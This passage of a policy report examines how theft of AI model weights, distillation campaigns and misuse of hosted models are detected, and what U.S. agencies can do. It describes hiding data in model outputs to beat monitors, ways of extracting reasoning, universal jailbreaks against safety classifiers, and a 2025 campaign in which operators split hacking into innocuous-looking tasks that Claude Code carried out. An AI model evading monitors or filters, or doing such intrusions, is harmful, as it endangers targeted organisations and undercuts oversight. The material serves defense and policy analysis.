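The monitor missed every one of these leaks on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the 200-day estimate, though a longer test might have caught some of them. Even undetected, the leaks would be slow. At about four bytes per token, 1,000 gigabytes of text a day is 250 billion tokens. A thief who controlled the whole service and hid 0.03 bits in each token would extract a little under 1 gigabyte a day. The full terabyte would take about three years, and a copy a tenth of the size would take about three and a half months.

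However, a small secret such as a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or a few dozen answers. A thief could use the key to decrypt a copy of the weights obtained some other way.

Verification also covers only this one channel, so it does not detect an employee copying the weights to a hard drive. It also fails if the thief can tamper with the trusted server or the records, or predict which answers the company will check.

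### The Linwei Ding case

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows how long an insider can go on copying files. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the 2024 indictment alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023.

Google had software to stop confidential data from leaving. Ding allegedly got past it by pasting the material into a note-taking app on his work laptop and saving the notes as PDFs before uploading them. Another employee allegedly scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in December 2023, which made it look as if Ding was at work when he was in China.

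That month, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Neither announcement gives the date Google discovered the copying. The download came about 19 months after the first upload, so by then Google either had not noticed the copying or had not cut off his access to the files. A grand jury indicted Ding on March 5, 2024, more than 21 months after the first upload.

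On January 29, 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In June the judge denied him an acquittal or a new trial but postponed the espionage question, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The judge later threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

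Ding took documents about Google's chips, networking and data-centre software, but no weights. His method would be impractical for copying a terabyte of weights, and a limit on outbound data would barely have slowed him down. RAND points out that some know-how can pass to a rival in a short conversation. The case is therefore good evidence that an insider can evade monitoring for months, but weak evidence about how quickly Google would notice someone copying its weights.

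### What federal agencies can see

These tools all run inside the companies, and the alarms go to company staff. CISA has no general power to watch a private company's network. The FBI can examine a company's internal logs if the company agrees or a court orders it. The NSA might learn of a theft by spying on the thieves' network. The agencies depend on the company to tell them about most of what happens on its own network.

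A company may not want to report a theft. RAND expects companies at security level 2 (SL2) and above to report severe breaches to law enforcement. At SL4, it also wants employees to know how to contact an outside body, such as the FBI, if they suspect unauthorised access involving a senior company official.

Rosen and Covino want the NSA to offer frontier developers and their data centres the voluntary threat detection it already provides to other industries. The NSA could presumably check a company's traffic for connections to servers it knows foreign hackers use, and so spot a connection that looks harmless to the company. That could shorten the delays in detecting a theft and notifying the government, but only at companies that sign up.

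Agencies can also help without access to the network. CSET notes that they can already share threat intelligence and their experience of running secure facilities, although some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it would reveal its source. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative has run exercises for AI-related cyber incidents. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* calls for classified briefings like those that critical infrastructure companies receive, and for one agency to lead the work.

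The government also has security resources that it generally reserves for itself and its contractors. Thiergart and colleagues mention NSA-certified encryption devices and a programme for trusted chip manufacturing. They are unsure whether a company's own background checks can ever be good enough for SL5.

### Should the government set the rules?

A company whose model weights are stolen suffers only part of the harm. If a foreign military uses the stolen model to attack power stations, the attack hurts people who had no say in how well the company protected it. RAND makes a similar point about leaving the decision to one company's security team. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that isolates its network may work more slowly than rivals that don't. A common rule would put the same burden on all American developers.

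A rule could also make companies start work on security early. Thiergart and colleagues warn that secure buildings and chips take years to plan and that companies can't add them at short notice. CSET thinks even developing the option to protect some weights from nation-states could take years, because it is hard to secure a model that huge numbers of untrusted people use.

But it isn't clear what the rule should require. Some of the specialists RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. A detailed rule would have to adopt one group's view, and could force companies to spend heavily on the wrong protections. RAND says its levels are not a compliance standard, and that overly prescriptive frameworks can distract an organisation from its own weaknesses. The government's own record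 also gives little confidence, since RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

Most current proposals would not compel companies to act. IFP wants the Defense Department, intelligence agencies, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and federally funded research centres to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Rosen and Covino suggest a small pilot with industry to find out whether advanced protections work for a model in use, and what they cost. Both would produce evidence needed to write a good rule, but a careless company could ignore the guidelines.

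The government could instead require a result and let the developer choose the method. The developer would have to show that copying its weights out through all its outbound connections would take longer than detecting and stopping the theft. RAND's SL4 already includes staged thefts, which could be used to measure how long detecting and stopping one takes. If the security team took four days to stop a staged theft and a useful copy could be sent out in 2.3 days, the developer would fail, whatever equipment it had bought. Inspectors would still have to decide how small a useful copy can be, and a real thief with years to prepare would probably be harder to catch than a colleague running a test.

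## Finding out after a model has been stolen or copied

A company that misses a theft in progress may never find out. Copying the weights leaves the original files in place and doesn't interrupt service to customers. If nobody checks the logs, the only remaining evidence is what the thief says, builds or does with the copy.

Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, cites a 2023 break-in at OpenAI in which a hacker got into the company's internal message channels and took details of how it develops its technology. The public learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024. Toner is the interim head of CSET and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

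### Signs from the thief's side

Weights are of little use without software to run them, so a foreign intelligence service that stole a model would need engineers, chips and probably some advice. American agencies might intercept messages between the people involved. Toner wants the FBI and the intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese companies have emails or memos describing plans to steal from American developers. A defector could supply the same information with more context, but agencies can't count on one coming forward, and analysts would want a second source before accusing a foreign government.

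A sudden rise in a rival's ability is easier to look for. Chinese models have trailed the best American models by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. If a Chinese company matched a new American model within three weeks, analysts would have good reason to investigate how it had done so.

But estimates of the normal gap range from three to eight months, so a theft that shortened it by a month or two might not stand out. A fast rise could also have causes other than stolen weights, such as good research or smuggled chips. And if a spy agency kept a stolen model for its own use, the public scores wouldn't change.

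Investigators might find signs of a copy in how it is used, for example if an attacker's tools worked just like those an American model writes. That would be weak evidence, because the attacker could have used the hosted model through a false account. They would have stronger evidence if they could examine the suspect model itself.

### Comparing the weights of two models

Model fingerprinting is a set of methods for testing whether one model derives from another. The most reliable ones need both sets of weights.

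Training starts from random numbers, so the units in each layer of a model (small groups of weights that respond to particular patterns) end up in an arbitrary order. Unit 37 in a stolen copy resembles unit 37 in the original, whereas unit 37 in a model that another company trained from scratch would do so only by chance. A tester measures how well the two models' units match in their actual order, then shuffles one model's units 999 times and measures the match after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the actual order has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching best, so the tester knows the false-alarm rate in advance.

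Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, ran tests of this kind on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. A thief can defeat the simple version by reordering the units, which doesn't change the model's answers, so they built a second test. It matches up the units twice, using different parts of each layer, and checks whether the two matchings agree. This test lacks the simple version's exact guarantee about false alarms, but it still worked after someone had retrained individual layers from scratch.

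Ordinary retraining therefore doesn't hide a theft from someone who has the suspect model's weights. A patient thief could instead use the stolen model to teach a new one that starts from random weights. The new model's weights would appear independent. This takes much more computing than a quick retraining, but no provider could block the thief's requests to the stolen model.

The bigger obstacle is getting the suspected copy's weights. Chinese companies publish many of their models' weights, and the original developer could test those in an afternoon. A foreign military would not publish a stolen model, so American agencies would have to steal a copy to test it.

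### Testing a model by its answers

When a suspect model is available only as a service, the tester has to rely on its answers. One approach is to prepare a question that only one model will answer in a particular way. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) asked models for a random number and added a string of apparent nonsense, tuned so that the target model would give a number chosen beforehand. A single question identified the target more than 95% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 0.2%.

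Those rates are good enough to confirm a suspicion but poor for searching many models. If one model in 1,000 were a stolen copy, a tester who tried the question on all of them would expect about two false alarms for each real find. The nonsense string also depends on the target's weights, so it still works after small changes to them, but heavier retraining could break it.

A second approach compares models' ordinary answers, because a derived model tends to continue a text with the same next word as its parent more often than unrelated models do. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) reports a test of this approach on more than 600 models. The test identified 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), far fewer than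 a frontier model, so these rates might not hold for frontier models.

A third method holds up well against retraining. Models remember text they saw late in training slightly better than text they saw early, and developers shuffle that text at random. If a suspect model's memory follows the original model's training order, the match would be very unlikely to arise by chance. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 retrained versions of open models. For all but six, the probability of so close a match by chance was about one in 100 million or less. But the tester has to estimate the probability the suspect model assigns to each piece of text, which a public chatbot usually doesn't reveal.

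Fingerprinting a model by its answers can also wrongly suggest that its weights were stolen. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days in 2026 and presented the replies as the work of its own Kimi model. Anyone fingerprinting Kimi during those days could have received Claude's answers and concluded that Moonshot had stolen Claude's weights, although Moonshot didn't need the weights to forward requests.

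### Copying abilities without the weights

Distillation is a separate way to copy a model's abilities, by training a second model on its answers. The most valuable answers include the reasoning the model writes out before it replies, because the second model learns more from the method than from the result.

Distilling a model yields less than stealing its weights, which gives the thief the whole model at once and the freedom to modify it. Toner told the senators that a developer cannot take a model wholesale through distillation. The developer can speed up or skip some stages of training, mainly producing training data, but still needs its own chips, researchers and methods.

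Detection is also different, because the provider handles every request. It can look at three things.

The first is links between accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers go through proxy services, which open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. In some cases the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

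Query patterns are another clue. A single request for careful data analysis looks innocent, but it is suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. Another, more careful developer first tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

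A high volume of queries can be hard to spot when it is spread across many accounts. According to Lawfare, Anthropic wrote to members of Congress that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make. The real rate was probably higher, since many accounts would have been active for only part of the period, but a provider that looked at each account separately could easily have missed the campaign.

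Some distillation involves no unusual activity for the provider to find. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts from data vendors of conversations that ordinary users had with Claude for their own reasons.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published reports on distillation early in the year, and Toner considered Anthropic's the most detailed. In February, Anthropic said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its models. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

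In September it reported campaigns by seven developers and gave totals for five. The totals cover different periods, so daily averages are easier to compare.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | not given |
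| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | over 1,500 |

Neither report says how long a campaign had been running when Anthropic first noticed it. The clearest early detection was of MiniMax's campaign, which Anthropic spotted before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the Claude model's launch.

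In the Alibaba case, Anthropic took at most 64 days to notice the campaign, attribute it and tell Congress. The campaign described in the letter began on April 22, and the press reported the letter on June 25. The letter went to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026).

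The campaign continued after it was noticed. The 151 million exchanges in the September report overlap with the 28.8 million in the letter. Even if all 28.8 million fell within May to July, another 122 million came after June 5 or were missing from the letter's count. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Anthropic then tried to make Claude's answers less useful for copying the model, as well as banning the people who requested them. Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, and new accounts can't edit earlier parts of a conversation, which is a common way to make the model reveal its original reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that these changes reduced harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent.

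The company can count only the distillation it recognises, so a campaign that had learned to hide would make the defences look successful. However, a delay at Z.ai is some evidence that the defences do work. Z.ai missed its November release date for GLM-5.5 partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

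### How serious is distillation?

Federal agencies and independent experts disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' model development. Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

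The advisory documents the scale of the copying better than its effect, and its dates conflict. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The agencies may have combined two periods, but the error makes the advisory's details harder to rely on.

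The delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that distillation matters a lot to at least one company, Z.ai. But in the same month Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models about three times its size. If that claim is right, Z.ai has real research ability of its own, as Toner argued Chinese developers generally do.

Ordinary use is also hard to separate from copying. AI companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and academics distil other people's. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that most distillation is fairly benign, such as using a model to clean up existing data, and that its benefits vary greatly between abilities. Filters will therefore block some requests from legitimate customers. Anthropic expects its filters to block harmless requests in fewer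 than 0.1% of cases, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). At that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them.

The American companies' main legal complaint is breach of contract, because the copiers broke their terms of service but took no files. Toner thought that recreating a competitor's training data might count as improperly acquiring trade secrets, which would be more serious but is legally unsettled. Using stolen payment cards and login details is plainly criminal, whatever a court decides about copying the models' answers.

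China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian has an interest of his own, as a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

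### What agencies have done and could add

The joint advisory came out on September 8, at least 20 months after the earliest campaigns it describes. It advises American companies to watch for signs such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, to share what they find with one another, and to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers. Altering answers could make them less useful to copiers without alerting them, but it could also give wrongly suspected customers worse answers without explanation.

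By September some of the copying had already produced finished models. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3, released in July, partly on data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June. A government warning that takes months will generally come too late to affect the model trained on the copied data, but it can still help companies protect later models.

Sharing information could help providers detect copying sooner, because each sees only part of a campaign. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers sent hacking problems to another American company's best model and used Claude mainly to grade the replies. They had given up on Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards got in the way, and chose models they considered less well protected. A provider that strengthens its own defences may therefore push the copying onto a competitor, which would benefit from a warning.

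Toner said the companies already share some information under a 2015 law on cyber threats, but their lawyers advise them to share as little as possible for fear of antitrust claims. She wants the Justice Department to state that the companies may work together against distillation and other misuse. This looks like the easiest of her proposals to carry out, since it needs no new law or money. She also asked the department to make sure that slow security clearances don't keep company staff from intelligence they need.

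The agencies could provide information that no provider has. Toner wants the FBI and intelligence services to establish whether Chinese companies coordinate their campaigns and whether the Chinese government helps them. The September advisory says the government was "likely" aware, which answers only a small part of those questions. She also raised the possibility of "defend forward" operations, in which American agencies disrupt attackers on their own networks.

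IFP would involve more of the government, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Commerce Department's export and testing offices. Toner warned against focusing too much on distillation, because staff who look for copying might otherwise be looking for Chinese cyberattacks.

### After a confirmed theft

Even if officials know that a foreign state has a complete copy of an American model's weights, they can't be sure that destroying it would leave the state without another.

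Federal agencies can try to limit the computing power available to run a stolen or copied model. On November 15, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued a rule, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, on remote access to advanced American chips in other countries. The rule took effect on November 19. It requires licences and aims to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power abroad. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times.

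Such a rule is much better at slowing the training of new models than at stopping the use of a stolen one. Toner puts the weights of a leading model at several terabytes. An Nvidia GB300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 11 of them could hold a three-terabyte model, and 16 would leave some spare memory for running it. At 16 chips per copy, the shipment of 17,544 chips that reached Megaspeed in November 2025 could run about 1,100 copies. Export controls can keep a thief from running a stolen model for millions of users, but a hacking unit needs only a few copies.

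Officials can also help likely targets prepare. The developer still has the original model, so it knows what the stolen copy can do and can search for the software flaws that the thief could find with it. Agencies can then help hospitals and utilities fix those flaws. Meanwhile, the FBI can look for the insider or security hole that allowed the theft, since the thief may be waiting to steal the next model. Prosecutions and sanctions might discourage other thieves, but they don't limit what this thief can do with the model.

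All of this depends on how soon officials find out. If Chinese developers are normally seven months behind, stealing a frontier model puts them roughly seven months ahead of where they would have been. Officials who learn of the theft within two weeks can use most of that time to strengthen defences. If they learn of it after eight months, Chinese developers may already have trained an equally good model, so the discovery mainly helps officials fix the security weakness that allowed the theft.

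Even when a theft is discovered quickly, responding to it is harder than stopping it would have been. One security team could have ended the theft by cutting one connection, but afterwards thousands of organisations have to fix their own systems, and the thief needs to find only one organisation that hasn't.

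## Detecting misuse of models that companies host

People who want a frontier model's help with a crime generally have to use the version its provider hosts, unless they have stolen the weights and can run the model in private. The provider is therefore usually the first to see the attempt, and often the only one. How early federal officials learn of it depends on how well the provider's monitoring works and what the provider tells them.

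### From a suspicious request to a ban

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a virus more contagious. The model's training may lead it to refuse. If the user disguises the request well enough to avoid a refusal, a filter may still catch it. Filters, also called classifiers, are usually smaller AI models that score text for danger. An input filter checks the request, while an output filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

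A user can rephrase a blocked question, so providers also look at the whole account. Their software can count how often the filters have flagged an account and, as when detecting distillation, look for links to other accounts. It can also search for known threats. Anthropic, for example, uses YARA rules, a standard format in which security teams describe malicious code.

If an account looks suspicious enough, a human investigator reads the conversations and tries to work out whether the user is a danger to the public or has a legitimate purpose, such as researching viruses or writing a novel. The company can then ban the account, warn other companies or call the FBI.

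Only the model's refusal and the filters work fast enough to stop the first dangerous answer. An investigation can take days, so it mostly limits what the user gets afterwards. Toner told the Senate that the leading companies' monitoring has had "mixed success" and that stricter checks would probably flag legitimate customers too.

### How well the filters hold

Testers evaluate a filter by trying to beat it. They mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a method that an attacker can reuse to get past the safeguards on most dangerous questions in a field.

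Some of the most detailed results come from Anthropic's own researchers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several generations of filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier system checked requests and answers separately, so it could miss an answer that looked harmless without the question. Its successor checks the two together. A third version reduces computation by running a lightweight filter on every exchange and a better one only on the roughly 10% that the lightweight filter flags.

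Anthropic offered rewards to people who could get past the filters on eight questions. The table counts serious failures, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Test queries | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
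| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap filter, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

At the first system's failure rate, the second would have had about four failures, so its two could be due to chance. The two newer systems together had seven failures, compared with about 15 expected at the first system's rate, and that difference is harder to attribute to chance. The comparison is still rough because Anthropic changed the questions and rewards before testing the third system.

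The final version adds a probe, which checks the model's internal activity, rather than its text, for signs of danger. The probe uses results the model has already computed, so running it takes almost no extra computation. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on this version without finding a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in full detail. This version flagged 0.05% of real customer traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation.

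However, people outside the reward scheme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, a month after the paper, Britain's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The 1,700 hours therefore show that the final version resists most skilled people, but not that it would resist a well-funded team.

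The UK's AI Security Institute has beaten the safeguards of every system it has tested, though doing so now takes longer. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the time needed to break some models' safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. This is consistent with the roughly 40-fold improvement in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Protection varies by type of misuse, however. Davies's team took about five hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes to get other harmful content.

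Davies also found that more capable models aren't reliably safer. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and he attributed the improvement in resistance to engineering work. A developer that invests less in safeguards can therefore release a very capable model that is easy to misuse.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, shows that companies differ greatly in how well their models resist jailbreaks. FAR.AI attacked four models in the same way and estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for a jailbreak that covered every subject tested and $24 for one that covered only hacking. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude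 Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above $14,000.

Those prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort, and an expert could probably do better. As with distillation, if two companies have strong filters, attackers may just switch to the other two.

Attackers who get past a filter don't always get the model's full ability. Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways of disguising requests on a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. This gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

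### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent filter produces mostly false alarms when real threats are very rare. In a hypothetical example, a provider handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its filter catches 99% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On a typical day, it catches all 10 dangerous conversations but also flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 10,000 flagged conversations is dangerous.

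If an investigator needed five minutes for each flagged conversation, the provider would need more than 1,000 people to read them all in a day. If a second, more careful filter removed 99% of the harmless conversations and kept 95% of the dangerous ones, about 1,000 harmless and 9 dangerous conversations would remain, and 11 people could read those in a day.

The provider could also look for accounts with several flags. Suppose the 100 million conversations come from 10 million accounts, with ten each, and the provider investigates any account with at least three flags in a day. If false alarms were random, only about one honest account a day would reach three. This rule would almost certainly catch an attacker who had all 10 dangerous conversations on one account. If the attacker instead used ten accounts, with one dangerous conversation on each, no account would get more than one flag from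 them, and the provider would have to find those flags among the 100,000 false ones.

False alarms also tend to recur for the same people. A vaccine researcher or a professional security tester might set off the filter every day, so a rule based on repeated flags will pick out many people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. The 99% is optimistic too, since a determined attacker can keep testing the filter until something gets through.

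### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case of misuse involved an attacker who spread the work across many accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

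Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in mainly to choose targets and approve the next stage. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They broke the attacks into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. A filter that judged one exchange at a time would have had little evidence of misuse.

Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2025 that one of the company's automated systems had raised an alert and that people then investigated.

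| Event | Date in 2025 |
|---|---|
| First confirmed attack activity | No more than two weeks before detection, so probably September |
| Anthropic detects the campaign | Mid-September |
| Anthropic bans accounts, tells victims and works with the authorities | Over the next ten days |
| Anthropic tells the public | November 13 |

Anthropic hasn't said on which of the ten days it first contacted the authorities. At worst, it told them roughly 24 days after the attacks began.

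Two weeks is quick for detecting state espionage, which can stay hidden for years, but slow compared with the attacks themselves. In one example in Anthropic's report, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target and break in, and needed no more than ten minutes of a person's time. In another, it spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database. At that pace, the group could break in and take what it wanted within a day. Detection therefore came too late for an organisation breached in the first week, though it could still protect those the group hadn't yet reached.

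Claude's mistakes gave the defenders some extra time. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes.

The timeline comes from Anthropic alone, and it describes a campaign that the company caught. Campaigns it missed could have run for much longer.

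In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a newer case involving suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and demands payment not to publish it. During their break-ins, they also stole keys to AI services, the codes that let a customer's software send requests to a model. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

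A stolen key makes account checks much less useful, because the requests seem to come from an established, paying customer. Three weeks was also far longer than the criminals needed. In another break-in, they went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic doesn't give the date it noticed the misuse or told the authorities.

### What agencies can see for themselves

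Federal agencies have no general access to what people ask hosted models. At the December hearing, Representative Dale Strong asked what the Department of Homeland Security and CISA can see when someone misuses an AI tool for hacking. Graham said he wasn't familiar with the details. His job is testing models rather than dealing with agencies, so his answer doesn't prove that the two agencies see nothing.

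Agencies and security companies can sometimes detect an attack from the victim's side. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-linked group that used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. One of its methods was to take over hotel Wi-Fi systems and send malware to guests. Microsoft had already published a report on that method in July.

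But a victim's computer may not show that an AI model helped, or whom the attackers plan to target next. This group also had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it, which makes alarms on the victim's side less dependable.

Biological misuse is even harder for outsiders to detect. Someone who asks a chatbot about pathogens doesn't have to access anyone else's network, so the provider's logs may hold the only early evidence.

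Intelligence agencies may also be able to get information through Section 702, a surveillance law that lets them compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. It is not publicly known whether they have used it on an AI provider. The law expired in 2026, but its last yearly court approval allows the programme to continue until March 2027, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

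### What the law lets providers share

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when a provider can send a conversation it finds alarming to the FBI. The Act generally bars companies that carry or store the public's messages from disclosing their contents, and from volunteering customer records to the government. A company may disclose either if the user consents, if it is protecting its own rights or property, or if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Otherwise investigators generally need a warrant to read the messages, though a subpoena is enough for basic details such as a customer's name and payment method.

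Congress wrote the act long before chatbots existed, and how far it covers a customer's conversation with a company's own model is unsettled. A cautious lawyer would assume that it applies. In that case, the emergency exception fits a user who says he will release a toxin tomorrow much better than one who has spent a month asking how to grow bacteria. The company's legal grounds for telling officials about the second user are weakest while there is still time to investigate, when officials would most want to know.

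Sharing is easier when the threat is a cyberattack. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and the government, even where other laws would forbid it. These indicators include the address of an attacker's server or a sample of malware. Companies must remove personal details they know are unrelated to the threat. The act protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over the sharing, including antitrust claims. The act doesn't cover a conversation about growing bacteria, because that isn't a cyber threat.

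It is also unclear how well the act covers new kinds of AI misuse. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, thinks the act's definitions could cover much of what AI companies need but wants Congress to add terms such as distillation, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

The act first expired at the end of September 2025, a few days after Anthropic's ten days of work on the espionage case. It has been on short-term extensions since then and has lapsed several times. The latest extension runs until December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want one until 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). On December 8, House lawmakers introduced a spending bill that would extend the act until March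 19.

The administration and members of both parties support a longer renewal. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants Congress to ban officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His likely successor as chair, the Democrat Maggie Hassan, co-sponsored a ten-year renewal, so the deadlock may end in 2027.

Daniel told Roll Call that companies already sharing information had mostly continued, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged others from starting. AI developers are more likely than banks to be new to sharing. He also said CISA now sends fewer alerts because of cuts to its staff and funding.

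### The clearinghouse handles software flaws

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, with the NSA and CISA, 30 days to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House announced it as GOLD EAGLE on July 14, 2026, twelve days after the deadline. Companies join voluntarily, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

If several companies use AI to scan the same widely used program, the clearinghouse can stop them from duplicating work, confirm which flaws are real and decide which need patches first. According to CyberScoop, the White House said at the launch that the clearinghouse was already receiving reports of flaws and prioritising patches.

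The order's description of GOLD EAGLE doesn't cover reports about people who misuse AI models. A provider that catches a hacker could tell GOLD EAGLE about the software flaw the hacker was exploiting, but would have to take the hacker's identity and methods to the FBI or CISA.

Fixing flaws quickly would reduce the damage from misuse that nobody detects, but it depends on thousands of organisations installing the patches. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, cited a 2025 Verizon report on flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as firewalls. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws, and the median fix took 32 days. Attackers can begin mass exploitation of flaws on CISA's list of known threats in a median of five days.

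In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, written with Nguyen, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that finding flaws is often easier than fixing them. He expects the government to struggle with a national repair campaign after cutting its cybersecurity workforce. He also suggests that the White House may have given the Treasury such a large role because the department is one of the few with enough capacity left.

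### Earlier warnings and ordinary users' privacy

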